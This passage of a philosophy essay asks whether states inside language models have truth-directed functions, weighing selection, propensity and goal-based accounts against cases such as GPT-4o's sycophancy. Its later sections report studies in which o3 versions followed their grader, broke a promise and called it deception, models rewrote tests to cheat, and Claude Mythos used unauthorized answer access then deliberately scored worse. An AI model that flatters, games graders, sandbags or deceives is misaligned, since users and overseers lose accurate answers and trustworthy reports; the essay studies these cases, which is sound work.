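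*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues instead that states in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. In the Kraków example, suppose that developers now fine-tune the model with raters who haven't heard about the move and so approve of "Warsaw". The answer is a failure that the raters missed if tuning gave the model the function of tracking truth, but a success if it gave the model the function of tracking human beliefs.

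A comparison with the frog supports the second reading. The frog's reward depends on the fly itself, because a pellet provides no nutrition even if it looks like a fly. The model's reward depends only on whether raters believe what it says, even when they are mistaken. Approval therefore corresponds to the fly in the model's history. Neander's approach to the toad doesn't lead to truth either, since the model detects wording. Truth has only an indirect influence, as a common cause of the text and the opinions of well-informed raters. Williams needs this influence to be enough, which is most plausible where raters check facts carefully and change their ratings when the facts turn out differently.

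Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that no indirect influence is enough. He accepts that training is selection, but objects that a model derives its connection to the world from its raters. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so selection acts on the same animal whose states represent flies. A language model, by contrast, only has to satisfy its raters, who are the ones dealing with the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly finds that models have access to truths only through the people who supply the text and ratings, and that those people can easily distort them.

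Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because it now means a deadly near-vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. He concludes that its states vary with text about a world and not with the world. The example is less damaging to the selected-effects account than it looks. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets also keeps snapping at them, and on that account this is a failure because function depends on the past. Similarly, the model would be wrong on Mars, but it could still have the function of being right.

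Borrowing is also common among people. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet their thoughts can still refer to it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes the same comparison, but uses it to settle only whether models have informational links to the world. Whether they have functions directed at the world is a separate question, and Cojocariu's point about the source of the reward still applies to it.

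Rewards that depend on the facts at least partly avoid this difficulty. For example, a program can check a sum without relying on anyone's opinion. In their restatement, Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite newer models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training favors states that help produce actions with the right physical results.

Even then, the state that training favors may track something other than the fact. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. They then tested the models on 512 other questions, each with a wrong suggestion. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one.

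Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, meaning that a trait spreads although the reward doesn't explicitly target it. But following suggestions was a way of getting sums right, unlike the greenness of the balls, which had no effect on their selection. On the selected-effects account, the function of following suggestions could therefore be to get sums right, and following a wrong suggestion would be a failure. The state behind the behavior would still vary with the user's suggestion instead of with the sum.

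A model could also come to track whatever its grader wants. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users, preferred something else. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose training stages are publicly available, and did not find it. So the tendency may depend on the model or the training, and a record that a program checked the answers doesn't establish whether the model came to track the truth or what its grader wants.

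### Practical success and truth

Tyler Burge raises a more general objection in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Natural selection favors whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce, and accuracy is not itself a practical benefit. An animal may gain nothing from an accurate perception and may survive because of an inaccurate one. Burge concludes that biological functions can't explain what it is for a state to be accurate, because performing a function well is a different kind of success from representing something accurately.

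Teleosemanticists usually answer that truth helps explain practical success. The vervet monkeys' eagle alarm promotes survival by occurring when eagles are near, and it represents the condition under which responding to it benefits the monkeys.

The answer works less well when a state is useful whether or not it is true. For example, an athlete may perform better because she overestimates her ability. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the mechanisms that form beliefs have the general function of producing true ones, even though some particular beliefs are useful for other reasons. But this reply works only if the beliefs those mechanisms produced in the past were usually useful because they were true.

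For a language model, the practical benefit is a training score, and Burge's gap between benefit and truth depends on how the developers calculate that score. The gap is small when a program checks the model's sums. It is larger when raters reward answers they like, because a falsehood they like then brings a benefit, as the athlete's confidence does. The teleosemantic answer can therefore justify attributing a truth-directed function in the first case without justifying it in the second.

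### What T would be for

In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the verdict on T's function depends on T's training history. If T has been through only pretraining, marking common text would have earned the top score, so the most natural verdict is that this is T's function. A truth-marking state could still exist earlier in the model's processing, to help predict different kinds of writer, but T would not be that state.

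If raters scored all 1,000 answers, they rewarded the false answer on the 40 questions they got wrong. Marking rater opinion would then have earned more reward than marking truth, and T's false answers to those 40 would be successes. If a program had scored all 1,000 correctly, marking truth would have earned more reward, and the same false answers would be failures.

The hardest case is one in which raters scored only the 960 questions on which they were right. Both tendencies would then have earned full marks, so the rewards can't distinguish them. Williams could argue that if T earned its marks by combining evidence about the subject, rather than by picking up cues about what people like the raters believe, then tracking truth was its means of winning approval. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* suggests the opposite verdict, since approval was what the raters supplied. Knowing every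 training score would not settle the dispute, which is about which cause of those scores fixes the function.

Most current models go through several kinds of training, which may favor different things. On the 60 myths, pretraining rewarded T for repeating the myth, and raters later rewarded it for the correction. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's functions depend on the recent selection that has maintained it, so an organ can lose an old function and gain a new one. On this view, the raters' standard replaces the pretraining standard wherever fine-tuning maintained or reshaped T. But fine-tuning covers far fewer subjects than pretraining, and if a myth never came up during fine-tuning, T's tendency to repeat it may survive only because nothing has acted against it.

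## Can a function depend on future success instead of past selection?

On the selected-effects account, T's function depends on what training rewarded. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) proposed the propensity account, on which function depends on future success instead. A state that helps a model stay in use could then have a function from the model's first day in service.

### Functions modeled on fitness

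Most bees never use their stings, so a sting can have a function it never performs. An event that never happens can't explain anything, so many philosophers defined functions by past events instead. Bigelow and Pargetter thought this unnecessary, because biologists had already solved a similar problem about fitness.

On the usual account, fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if someone did. Similarly, a fit animal has a good chance of surviving and reproducing in its environment, though it may still die young in a rockfall. Because fitness is not the same as actual survival, it can help explain survival. This answers critics of Darwin who used to object that "the survival of the fittest" is empty because the fittest are simply those that survive.

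Bigelow and Pargetter treat functions in the same way. A trait has a function when it gives its bearer a standing tendency, or propensity, that makes survival more likely:

P(survival in the habitat with the trait) > P(survival in the habitat without it)

They leave open how large the difference must be. They reach this view by asking why a history of selection matters. Sweating helped animals survive by cooling them when they were hot. A useless trait might also accompany survival through a long run of flukes, but nobody would say it had a function. They conclude that function depends on the propensity that made success likely, and sweating had that propensity before it had helped a single animal. The first animal to sweat therefore had a trait with a function, and this can help explain why the trait spread. On the selected-effects account, the trait gains its function only after it has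 been selected, so the function can't explain that spread.

The same reasoning applies to Swampman and to Bigelow and Pargetter's larger example, a world exactly like this one that came into existence by chance five minutes ago.

Propensities depend on surroundings, since thick fur helps in the Arctic and harms in a desert. Bigelow and Pargetter therefore count only survival in the creature's natural habitat. When the environment changes suddenly, people go on treating the old one as natural for a while, then switch to the new one. Once they switch, a trait that no longer helps has lost its function. Bigelow and Pargetter accept that the moment of switching is vague. They also apply the term "habitat" to parts of the body. A kidney's habitat is a healthy body of the usual kind, so a healthy kidney still performs its function in someone dying of heart disease.

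For artifacts, the tentative proposal is to replace survival with selection by people. A feature of a tool has a function if its effects make people likely to select the tool. The function depends on what people want when they select the tool, not on the designer's original plan.

### What survives, and where?

To apply the account to T, we must decide what the bearer is, what counts as its survival, and which surroundings are its natural habitat. These choices are usually easier in biology.

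A running copy of a model is a poor choice of bearer. It lasts until someone shuts down the process, which may depend on server traffic and hardly at all on T. A weights file is better, because it stores the tendency to produce T, and people can copy it, keep it in service or withdraw it. Storage alone shouldn't count as survival, since a forgotten file may last for decades regardless of what T does. Continued use and copying are better measures, because T affects the model's answers, and the answers affect whether people want the model.

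The bearer could also be a line of models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the year after its May 2024 release in ChatGPT, each made by fine-tuning a pretrained base model. A new version may therefore be more like the previous version's younger sibling than its child. If survival means serving as the base of a successor, the pretrained model survives, but a state that first appeared in fine-tuning does not.

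Developers may still reproduce that state's effects. Bigelow and Pargetter describe something similar in the history of tools. Artisans copy a tool that works well, including the shape that gives it balance, without knowing why the shape helps.

A model's natural habitat includes everyone who affects whether it stays in use, such as customers, the company's managers and the people who test it. Bigelow and Pargetter note that "natural habitat" is ambiguous for domestic animals. The term is more ambiguous for a weights file, because copies of the file can run in a hospital and in a companionship app at the same time.

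### One network, two habitats

Suppose the model in the invented example has finished training and T matches the raters' opinions on all 1,000 questions. The model then answers 960 correctly. Without T, it would guess and get about 500 right.

Two firms run identical copies of the network. The first firm's customers check every answer against the facts. The second firm's customers share the raters' opinions and approve of any answer that agrees with those opinions. At both firms, the chance that customers renew equals the share of answers they accept. T raises that chance from 50 to 96 percent at the first firm and from 50 to 100 percent at the second.

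To see which property of T keeps the model in service, imagine correcting T on the 40 questions where the raters are wrong. The chance of renewal would rise from 96 to 100 percent in the first firm and fall from 100 to 96 percent in the second. In the first habitat, then, T's function is to mark truth, which it does imperfectly. In the second, its function is to mark opinion, which it does perfectly. The weights are the same in both. (Whether the 40 errors in the first firm are malfunctions is a harder question, since the account ties functions to what things are now disposed to do.)

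Even if T helps in the first firm by marking well-informed opinion, it helps only to the extent that the opinion is true.

Most real habitats are mixed. Suppose that a share p of customers check the answers to the 40 questions. Suppose also that a customer who catches a falsehood is k times as likely to leave as a customer who doesn't check and hears an unwelcome truth. A false answer then costs the model p × k, and a true answer costs 1 − p. Truth does better when

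p > 1/(1 + k)

More than half of the customers must check if k is 1, but just over a tenth is enough if k is 9. A habitat can favor truth even when few people in it check anything, as long as the errors they catch lead to large losses.

### Two tests from the history of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating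 user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, adds that the winning version brought users back more often.

The update lasted only a few days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Flattery had made the update more likely to last in the habitat of the A/B tests, but it seems to have had the opposite effect in the wider habitat, which included a public backlash and the company's own standards.

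This withdrawal is weak evidence that retention favors truth. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the answers as overly supportive but disingenuous and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company was correcting flattery, and a less flattering model is not necessarily more accurate. According to The Decoder, the restored version also had problems with flattery. A single withdrawal is also weak evidence of a propensity. Mitchell's *Function, Fitness and Disposition* gives the example of identical twins who are equally fit although one happens to die before having children.

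The second episode looks worse for truth. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the replacement for GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT for most users. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that GPT-5 made 80 percent fewer factual errors in its reasoning mode, and that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. Many users still demanded the old model under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back as an option within days.

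Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent said the user depended on it for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, classified a much larger set of posts that ran until March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 31 percent cited its style or the quality of its responses. Accuracy was not a separate category, though some users may have included it in quality. Neither set represents ordinary users, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

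*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. On the propensity account, a state that produced this attunement would have had a function in that habitat, because it led people to campaign for the model's return.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI 2026). That figure doesn't show that most users preferred accuracy, since GPT-4o was no longer the default. OpenAI had also used the protesters' feedback to shape the personality of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of GPT-4o's warmth may have remained in ChatGPT after the model was retired.

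Whether GPT-4o survived depends on the choice of bearer. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says it remained available through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. But Wu found that the newest fixed version there dated from November 2024. By four days after the retirement, OpenAI had removed the API name for the later version used in ChatGPT. One weights file therefore stayed in use while another with the same public name went out of service.

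### What users reward

Several experiments have measured more directly what makes people return to a model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13 percent higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 percent said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one. Those participants were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

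Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested it with simulated users who pressed it to accept wrong answers. The model answered correctly 81.9 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent when told to put agreement first. Real users found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the others. However, they were discussing policy opinions or getting feedback on emails, so they had little chance to benefit from its accuracy, and they may have disliked its manner. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not significantly improve its ratings.

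*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making incentivized decisions, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants found an extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and weaker evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary model also improved their accuracy on tasks with correct answers. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as they want.

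These results fit the formula for mixed habitats. Accuracy is most likely to be rewarded where errors are easy to see and have serious consequences, as when a programmer runs code that a model wrote. Where users can't or don't check, approval depends more on how the answer sounds.

But T can still have a truth-directed function if users prefer warmth, because warmth and accuracy may depend on different states. The propensity account compares a model that has T with the same model without it. Users who wanted GPT-4o back were choosing between two capable models, and they might still have abandoned either one if it had started guessing at simple facts. Their choice shows that they wanted more than accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy played no part in keeping them. For a state like T, the decisive test would be to weaken or correct it and measure whether users stay, especially on questions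 where truth and popular opinion differ.

### Why is the trait there?

Mitchell objects that a propensity can't explain why a trait exists, which is what functions usually explain. In many primates, males are larger than females. One hypothesis was that size helps males compete for mates, and another was that it lets the two sexes eat different foods. Researchers compared species and found the size difference in polygamous ones, where males compete most, which supported the first hypothesis. On the selected-effects account, helping males compete for mates explains why males are large, because large males won more mates and passed on their size. The same function on the propensity account explains only why a large male is likely to have more offspring than a small one.

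The objection applies to T. T's usefulness to customers can explain why a model with T outlasts a model without it, but not why the model has T, because training produced T before any customer saw the finished model.

Mitchell also warns against treating a benefit as an explanation. Anthropologists had explained ritual warfare among the Maring people of Papua New Guinea partly by its useful effects, such as redistributing land. One of them, Andrew Vayda, later called this reasoning a fallacy, because a benefit doesn't produce a practice unless some mechanism connects them. He then collected evidence that people had consciously fought over land when it was scarce.

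Bigelow and Pargetter can reply that a propensity explains why a trait persists. A model may still be in service in its second year partly because of what T did for it in its first year. This reply works for whole models but less well for their states. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it brought back every state that version could produce, whether or not the state had helped. T might therefore persist for reasons unrelated to its effects.

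A better reply is Mitchell's own conclusion that the two accounts answer different questions. A model's training history explains how it came to have T. Whether T's accuracy now helps keep the model in service depends on the model's propensities, and the history may be a poor guide to those if the users have changed.

Mitchell also argues that identical traits with identical present benefits can have different functions. The monarch butterfly's bright colors warn birds that it tastes bad. The viceroy has nearly the same colors but, as she describes it, tastes fine, so its colors deceive birds. She concludes that history matters to function. However, the present habitat also distinguishes the two cases. The viceroy's colors protect it only while enough monarchs live nearby to teach birds to avoid those colors, whereas the monarch's colors would work without any viceroys.

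### Help that comes by accident

The propensity account can easily exclude pure luck. If a model stays in service because its rival's servers caught fire, none of the model's own states had a standing tendency to keep it in service. Reliable side effects, such as the sound of the heart, are harder to exclude. The sound helps doctors save lives, so the account seems to imply that alerting doctors is one of the sound's functions.

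Bigelow and Pargetter admit that this seems wrong. They reply that the heart's sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. Hearts would make it whether or not doctors listened, so its usefulness doesn't help preserve it. Bigelow and Pargetter suggest that a more careful version of the account might exclude such automatic contributions, but they don't develop one.

The same problem could arise for a network. Suppose a company uses a probe to read T, and keeps the model in service partly because the probe catches false answers. T then helps the model survive by informing the company's monitors. If the model would have T anyway, because it needs T to answer questions, then informing the monitors is like the sound of the heart, and the more careful version would not count it as a function. But suppose the company starts rejecting any new model in which the probe no longer works. Informing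 the monitors would then help determine whether later models have T at all, and even the more careful version would have to count it as a function.

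## Can a function come from serving a goal?

On the goal-contribution account, a state inside a model can have a function just because it regularly serves a goal, such as a user's goal of finding out when the last train leaves. The state needs no history of selection, and it need not help keep the model in service. Most of the account's difficulties concern whose goals count and what it takes to have a goal.

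### From thermostats to organisms

The account draws on research from the 1940s on machines that correct their own course. A homing missile turns when its target turns, and a thermostat shuts off the heating when the room gets too warm. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, writing in 1961 and 1979, asked what such machines have in common with living things, such as a human body that keeps its temperature near 37°C. He relied on two features:

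- **Plasticity:** The system can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes.
- **Persistence:** When something would knock the system off course, it changes its behavior to compensate.

A system with both features is goal-directed in Nagel's sense, even if it has no mind. A part of such a system has a function if its effects help the system reach or maintain its goal. Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that this requirement prevents things from having functions merely because they have effects. The moon causes the tides, but that isn't its function, because it doesn't serve a goal-directed system by causing them.

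Christopher Boorse gave a more exact definition in 1976. A part X of a goal-directed system S performs the function Z at time t if X is doing Z at t and its doing Z contributes causally to a goal of S. By this definition, a pocketbook that happens to stop a bullet performs the function of protecting a soldier, even if this happens only once. It doesn't *have* that function, because it doesn't regularly stop bullets. Boorse couldn't say exactly how often a contribution must recur before it counts as a function the thing has. He also accepted that if most people wore glasses, holding them up could become a function of the nose, a conclusion other philosophers reject.

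On this definition, one activity can have several functions. Eating insects keeps a bird alive, but it arguably also helps the bird's species and genes survive, and it keeps the insect population in balance. Which function someone means depends on the system and goal they are talking about.

According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, goal-directedness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's parts to have functions. In 2017, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini published a goal-based account that starts from organisms instead. As they summarize it in *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, functions are stable causal contributions to the objective goals of organisms in a biological population. The definition covers both artifacts and the traits of organisms.

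Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, names four such goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. He calls them goals in the minimal sense that they take work to achieve and that a population would eventually die out if all its members failed at them. The function of a trait, or of an artifact that organisms build and use, is to make a stable contribution to these goals. A trait or artifact that can't make the contribution still has the function if some others of its type can, which allows for malfunction.

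Asking a chatbot for the capital of Poland rarely serves survival or reproduction. Piccinini's 2020 chapter *Functional Mechanisms* can accommodate such cases more easily because it also recognizes nonbiological goals, which are any other goals that organisms pursue, such as learning a fact.

In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini discusses a problem that he credits to Elselijn Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralyzed it. It contributes the same amount to the owner's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini's solution is that an organ may neglect one function without malfunctioning when the organism has a more urgent use for the same limited resources, such as blood. A similar distinction would apply to networks. If a model has to answer within a tight limit, it may skip the steps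 that would make T accurate. T's errors would then result from the need for speed and would not be malfunctions, whereas the same errors caused by a corrupted weights file would be.

### Purposes borrowed from people

Under Piccinini's definition, only organisms have goals, so T can have a function only by serving people. In the invented example, T matches the raters' opinions on all 1,000 questions, and therefore the truth on 960. A user who wants the facts would be better off if someone corrected T on the other 40, so T serves this user by marking truth, though imperfectly. A company whose goal is high ratings would be worse off after the correction, so T serves the company perfectly by marking opinion.

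The propensity account led to a similar pair of verdicts, but about two copies of the network in two habitats. Here a single copy can have both functions during one conversation, so T can fail on one of the 40 questions only relative to a specified goal. That is unsurprising for a tool, since a knife can be good for butter and bad for bread. It is stranger for anything like a belief, because someone who believes that snow is black is mistaken, whatever other people might gain from that belief.

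Some philosophers think an artifact's function depends on intentions and not on what the artifact contributes. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, holds that the function of a fire escape is escape from fire, even if nobody ever uses it that way or people find other uses for it. This view easily covers a device that is the first of its kind, and it also covers devices that never work. For example, the nineteenth-century penitentiary had the function of making prisoners penitent, although it failed to. On Piccinini's definition, by contrast, at least some things of a type must be able to perform a function before any of them can have it.

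*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies the intention view to language models by comparing them to a thermostat whose display reads 70.3°F. The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Likewise, a language model has the function of producing true and relevant sentences because its designers intended it to produce them. An accidental duplicate of the model would lack this function on the intention view, but on the goal-contribution account the duplicate could acquire it as soon as people began to rely on it regularly.

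The intention view works better for a whole model than for T. Nobody designed T, and the developers may not know that it exists. Neander's 1991 definition of an artifact's function helps a little, because it includes the purpose for which someone merely keeps a thing. A developer who discovered T with a probe and kept the model because of it would give T a function in this sense. On the goal-contribution account, if T helps users learn facts, it has that function even if nobody has ever looked inside the model.

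The account also avoids a dispute over whose intentions count. In Millikan's theory, every tool has the functions that its designers intended. Beth Preston objects that this arbitrarily favors designers over users. A goal-contribution theorist can accept both the designers' and the users' functions, but must then also accept the conflicting verdicts on the 40 questions.

Either way, T's truth-directed function would be borrowed, since it depends on what people want from the model. Piccinini makes a similar distinction about meaning. The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish, so its meaning must come from the people who use it. The meaning of data in an ordinary computer is also borrowed, because programmers and users ensure that the machine's operations suit what the data are about. But in a learning network, he argues, training shapes the internal states and the operations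 on them together, so nobody has to match them up.

Piccinini doesn't think this is enough for a network's states to have meaning of their own. Brains also control a body, get feedback on their actions almost at once, and generate several kinds of internal reward and punishment. He wrote this in 2022. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks now gives models some feedback on the effects of their actions, but those models still learn mostly from a score that an external program assigns.

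A borrowed function is a real function, and it sets a standard that T can fail to meet. But it is little evidence that a model has anything like beliefs, since the thermostat's sensor also has a borrowed function, that of varying with whether the room is warm. A borrowed truth-directed function would also disappear if everyone began using the model only to write fiction, even if nothing inside the model changed.

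### Measuring whether a system has a goal

T could have a function that didn't depend on people if the network had a goal of its own. Nagel's and Boorse's definitions allow this because they don't restrict goals to organisms. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) found strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but left open whether they have goals. They asked whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal, and judged the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

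Nagel's two features are an imperfect test, because systems can pursue goals without reaching them. A missile that misses its target was still aiming at it, which is hard to explain if we identify goals by what a system achieves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that allows for failure. It builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behavior.

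Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, we first choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese, and assign a value of +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Next, we work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random behavior that achieves that level of success, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.) In this example the probability of moving toward the cheese is

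P(toward) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. If β is about 0.69, P is 0.8, which fits the actual mouse best.

Finally, we compare this prediction with a coin toss. We score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the mouse did. The goal-based prediction averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The coin toss averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

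The same calculation works for the invented model, with "getting the cheese" replaced by "giving the answer that the raters approve" or "giving the true answer". The model matches the raters every time, so it scores 0.69 for approval. It matches the truth on 960 questions, which gives 0.53, and common text on 940, which gives 0.47. Approval therefore best predicts its behavior, and on this basis T's function would be to mark rater opinion. But the lead over truth comes entirely from the 40 questions on which the raters are wrong. On the other 960 alone, approval and truth would both score 0.69.

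MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without being blown off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the best route scored lower, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. For the same reason, if a language model's supposed goal is merely to write something plausible, success is weak evidence that it has that goal.

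The score depends heavily on which goals researchers test. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of doing what it does, so measuring a language model against its own text reveals little. But a low score may only mean that the researchers didn't think of the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a false goal may predict behavior well in familiar conditions because it coincides with the real one. They suggest that changing the conditions might help tell the two apart.

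### Models that please their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the study mentioned earlier of whether reinforcement learning teaches models to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. In ordinary training, a model that pursues the grader's approval can behave identically to one that does what its developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the model had read.

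The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of Python code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style that its own grader supposedly liked, the researchers concluded that the model was following the grader. The two preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials, models that read about only one party's preference sometimes inferred that everyone shared it.

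Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader. They attribute this error to weak training of that model. They may be right, but the error leaves some doubt about small differences the method finds.

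The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or European Union law, which served as a control. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

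A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
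|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat by rewriting the tests for their code. On a question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version Redwood trained, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

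This is fairly good evidence that the late version of o3 had something like a goal in Nagel's sense. Its behavior reversed when the documents did, while its agreement with the grader stayed the same. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not produce that pattern. But the evidence comes from one training run, and mostly from short tasks. The late version might also have followed some other party even more closely if the researchers had included that party. In the separate study mentioned earlier, vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3.

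If a network has the goal of pleasing its grader, its states have functions that serve that goal. On the 40 questions where human raters are wrong, a T that marked the raters' opinion would serve that goal best. If the grader is a program, the network would often need to track facts, because the program's grade depends on them.

### Why a deceiver needs the truth

A system whose goal was to mislead people would depend even more on how well T tracks the truth. Suppose a model tries to answer all 1,000 questions falsely by reversing what T indicates. If T marks truth perfectly, all 1,000 answers are false. If T marks rater opinion, the model accidentally gives true answers to the 40 questions where the raters are wrong, and if T marks common text, it does so on 100 questions.

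T therefore has a truth-directed function in this model, although the function of the model's outputs is to mislead. When T is wrong, T fails, and so does the true answer that results, because it was supposed to mislead. In a related result, a system that always avoids the truth scores 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of telling the truth, the same as a system that always tells it, because the truth predicts every answer in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues note that a plus or minus sign could distinguish the two.

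A more realistic deceiver would lie only occasionally, and would need to know which lies people could detect. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Doing this on purpose requires some way of telling which solutions are better.

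Their own experiment provides another example. In one transcript, the late version of o3 reasoned that the grader would run tests and that the tests would fail if it gave up honestly. It then promised not to use the editing tool and used it anyway. Its written reasoning called this "explicit deception." The promise was false, but the plan depended on accurate information about the tests and the tool. (Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, and written reasoning doesn't reveal which internal states carried the information.)

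A system that lies has to track the truth in order to avoid it, but one that flatters only has to track what its listeners would like to hear. If nobody ever checks its answers, a state that marks their opinions is enough, and tracking the facts would add nothing. So false outputs don't show whether a model has a state for tracking truth.

In the deceiver, T's functions also depend on whose goal we consider. T helps the model mislead its users, so it doesn't serve their goal of learning facts. But if the developers attach a probe to T and use it to catch lies, T also serves the developers' goal. Boorse's answer about noses and glasses implies that once the developers relied on T regularly, catching lies would become one of its functions, in addition to helping the model deceive.

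### Do goals presuppose representation?

A critic could object that this approach is circular, because goals seem to involve representation. Wanting a glass of water, for example, seems to involve representing oneself drinking it. Suppose that T represents facts because it has a truth-directed function, that it has this function because it serves the network's goal, and that the network has a goal because it represents one. Representation has then been explained in terms of representation.

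The objection applies to some definitions of a network's goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so behaving in ways that earn high scores isn't enough. Reward-seeking in this sense might help explain what T is for if some other state represents the grader, but it can't explain how a network comes to represent anything at all.

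Borrowed functions avoid the circle because the users' goals depend on the users' minds and not on T. But the users' own mental states must also get their functions from somewhere. Piccinini's minimal goals are meant to end this regress. Survival is a goal for bacteria because they must work at it or die out, so a bacterium can have this goal without representing it.

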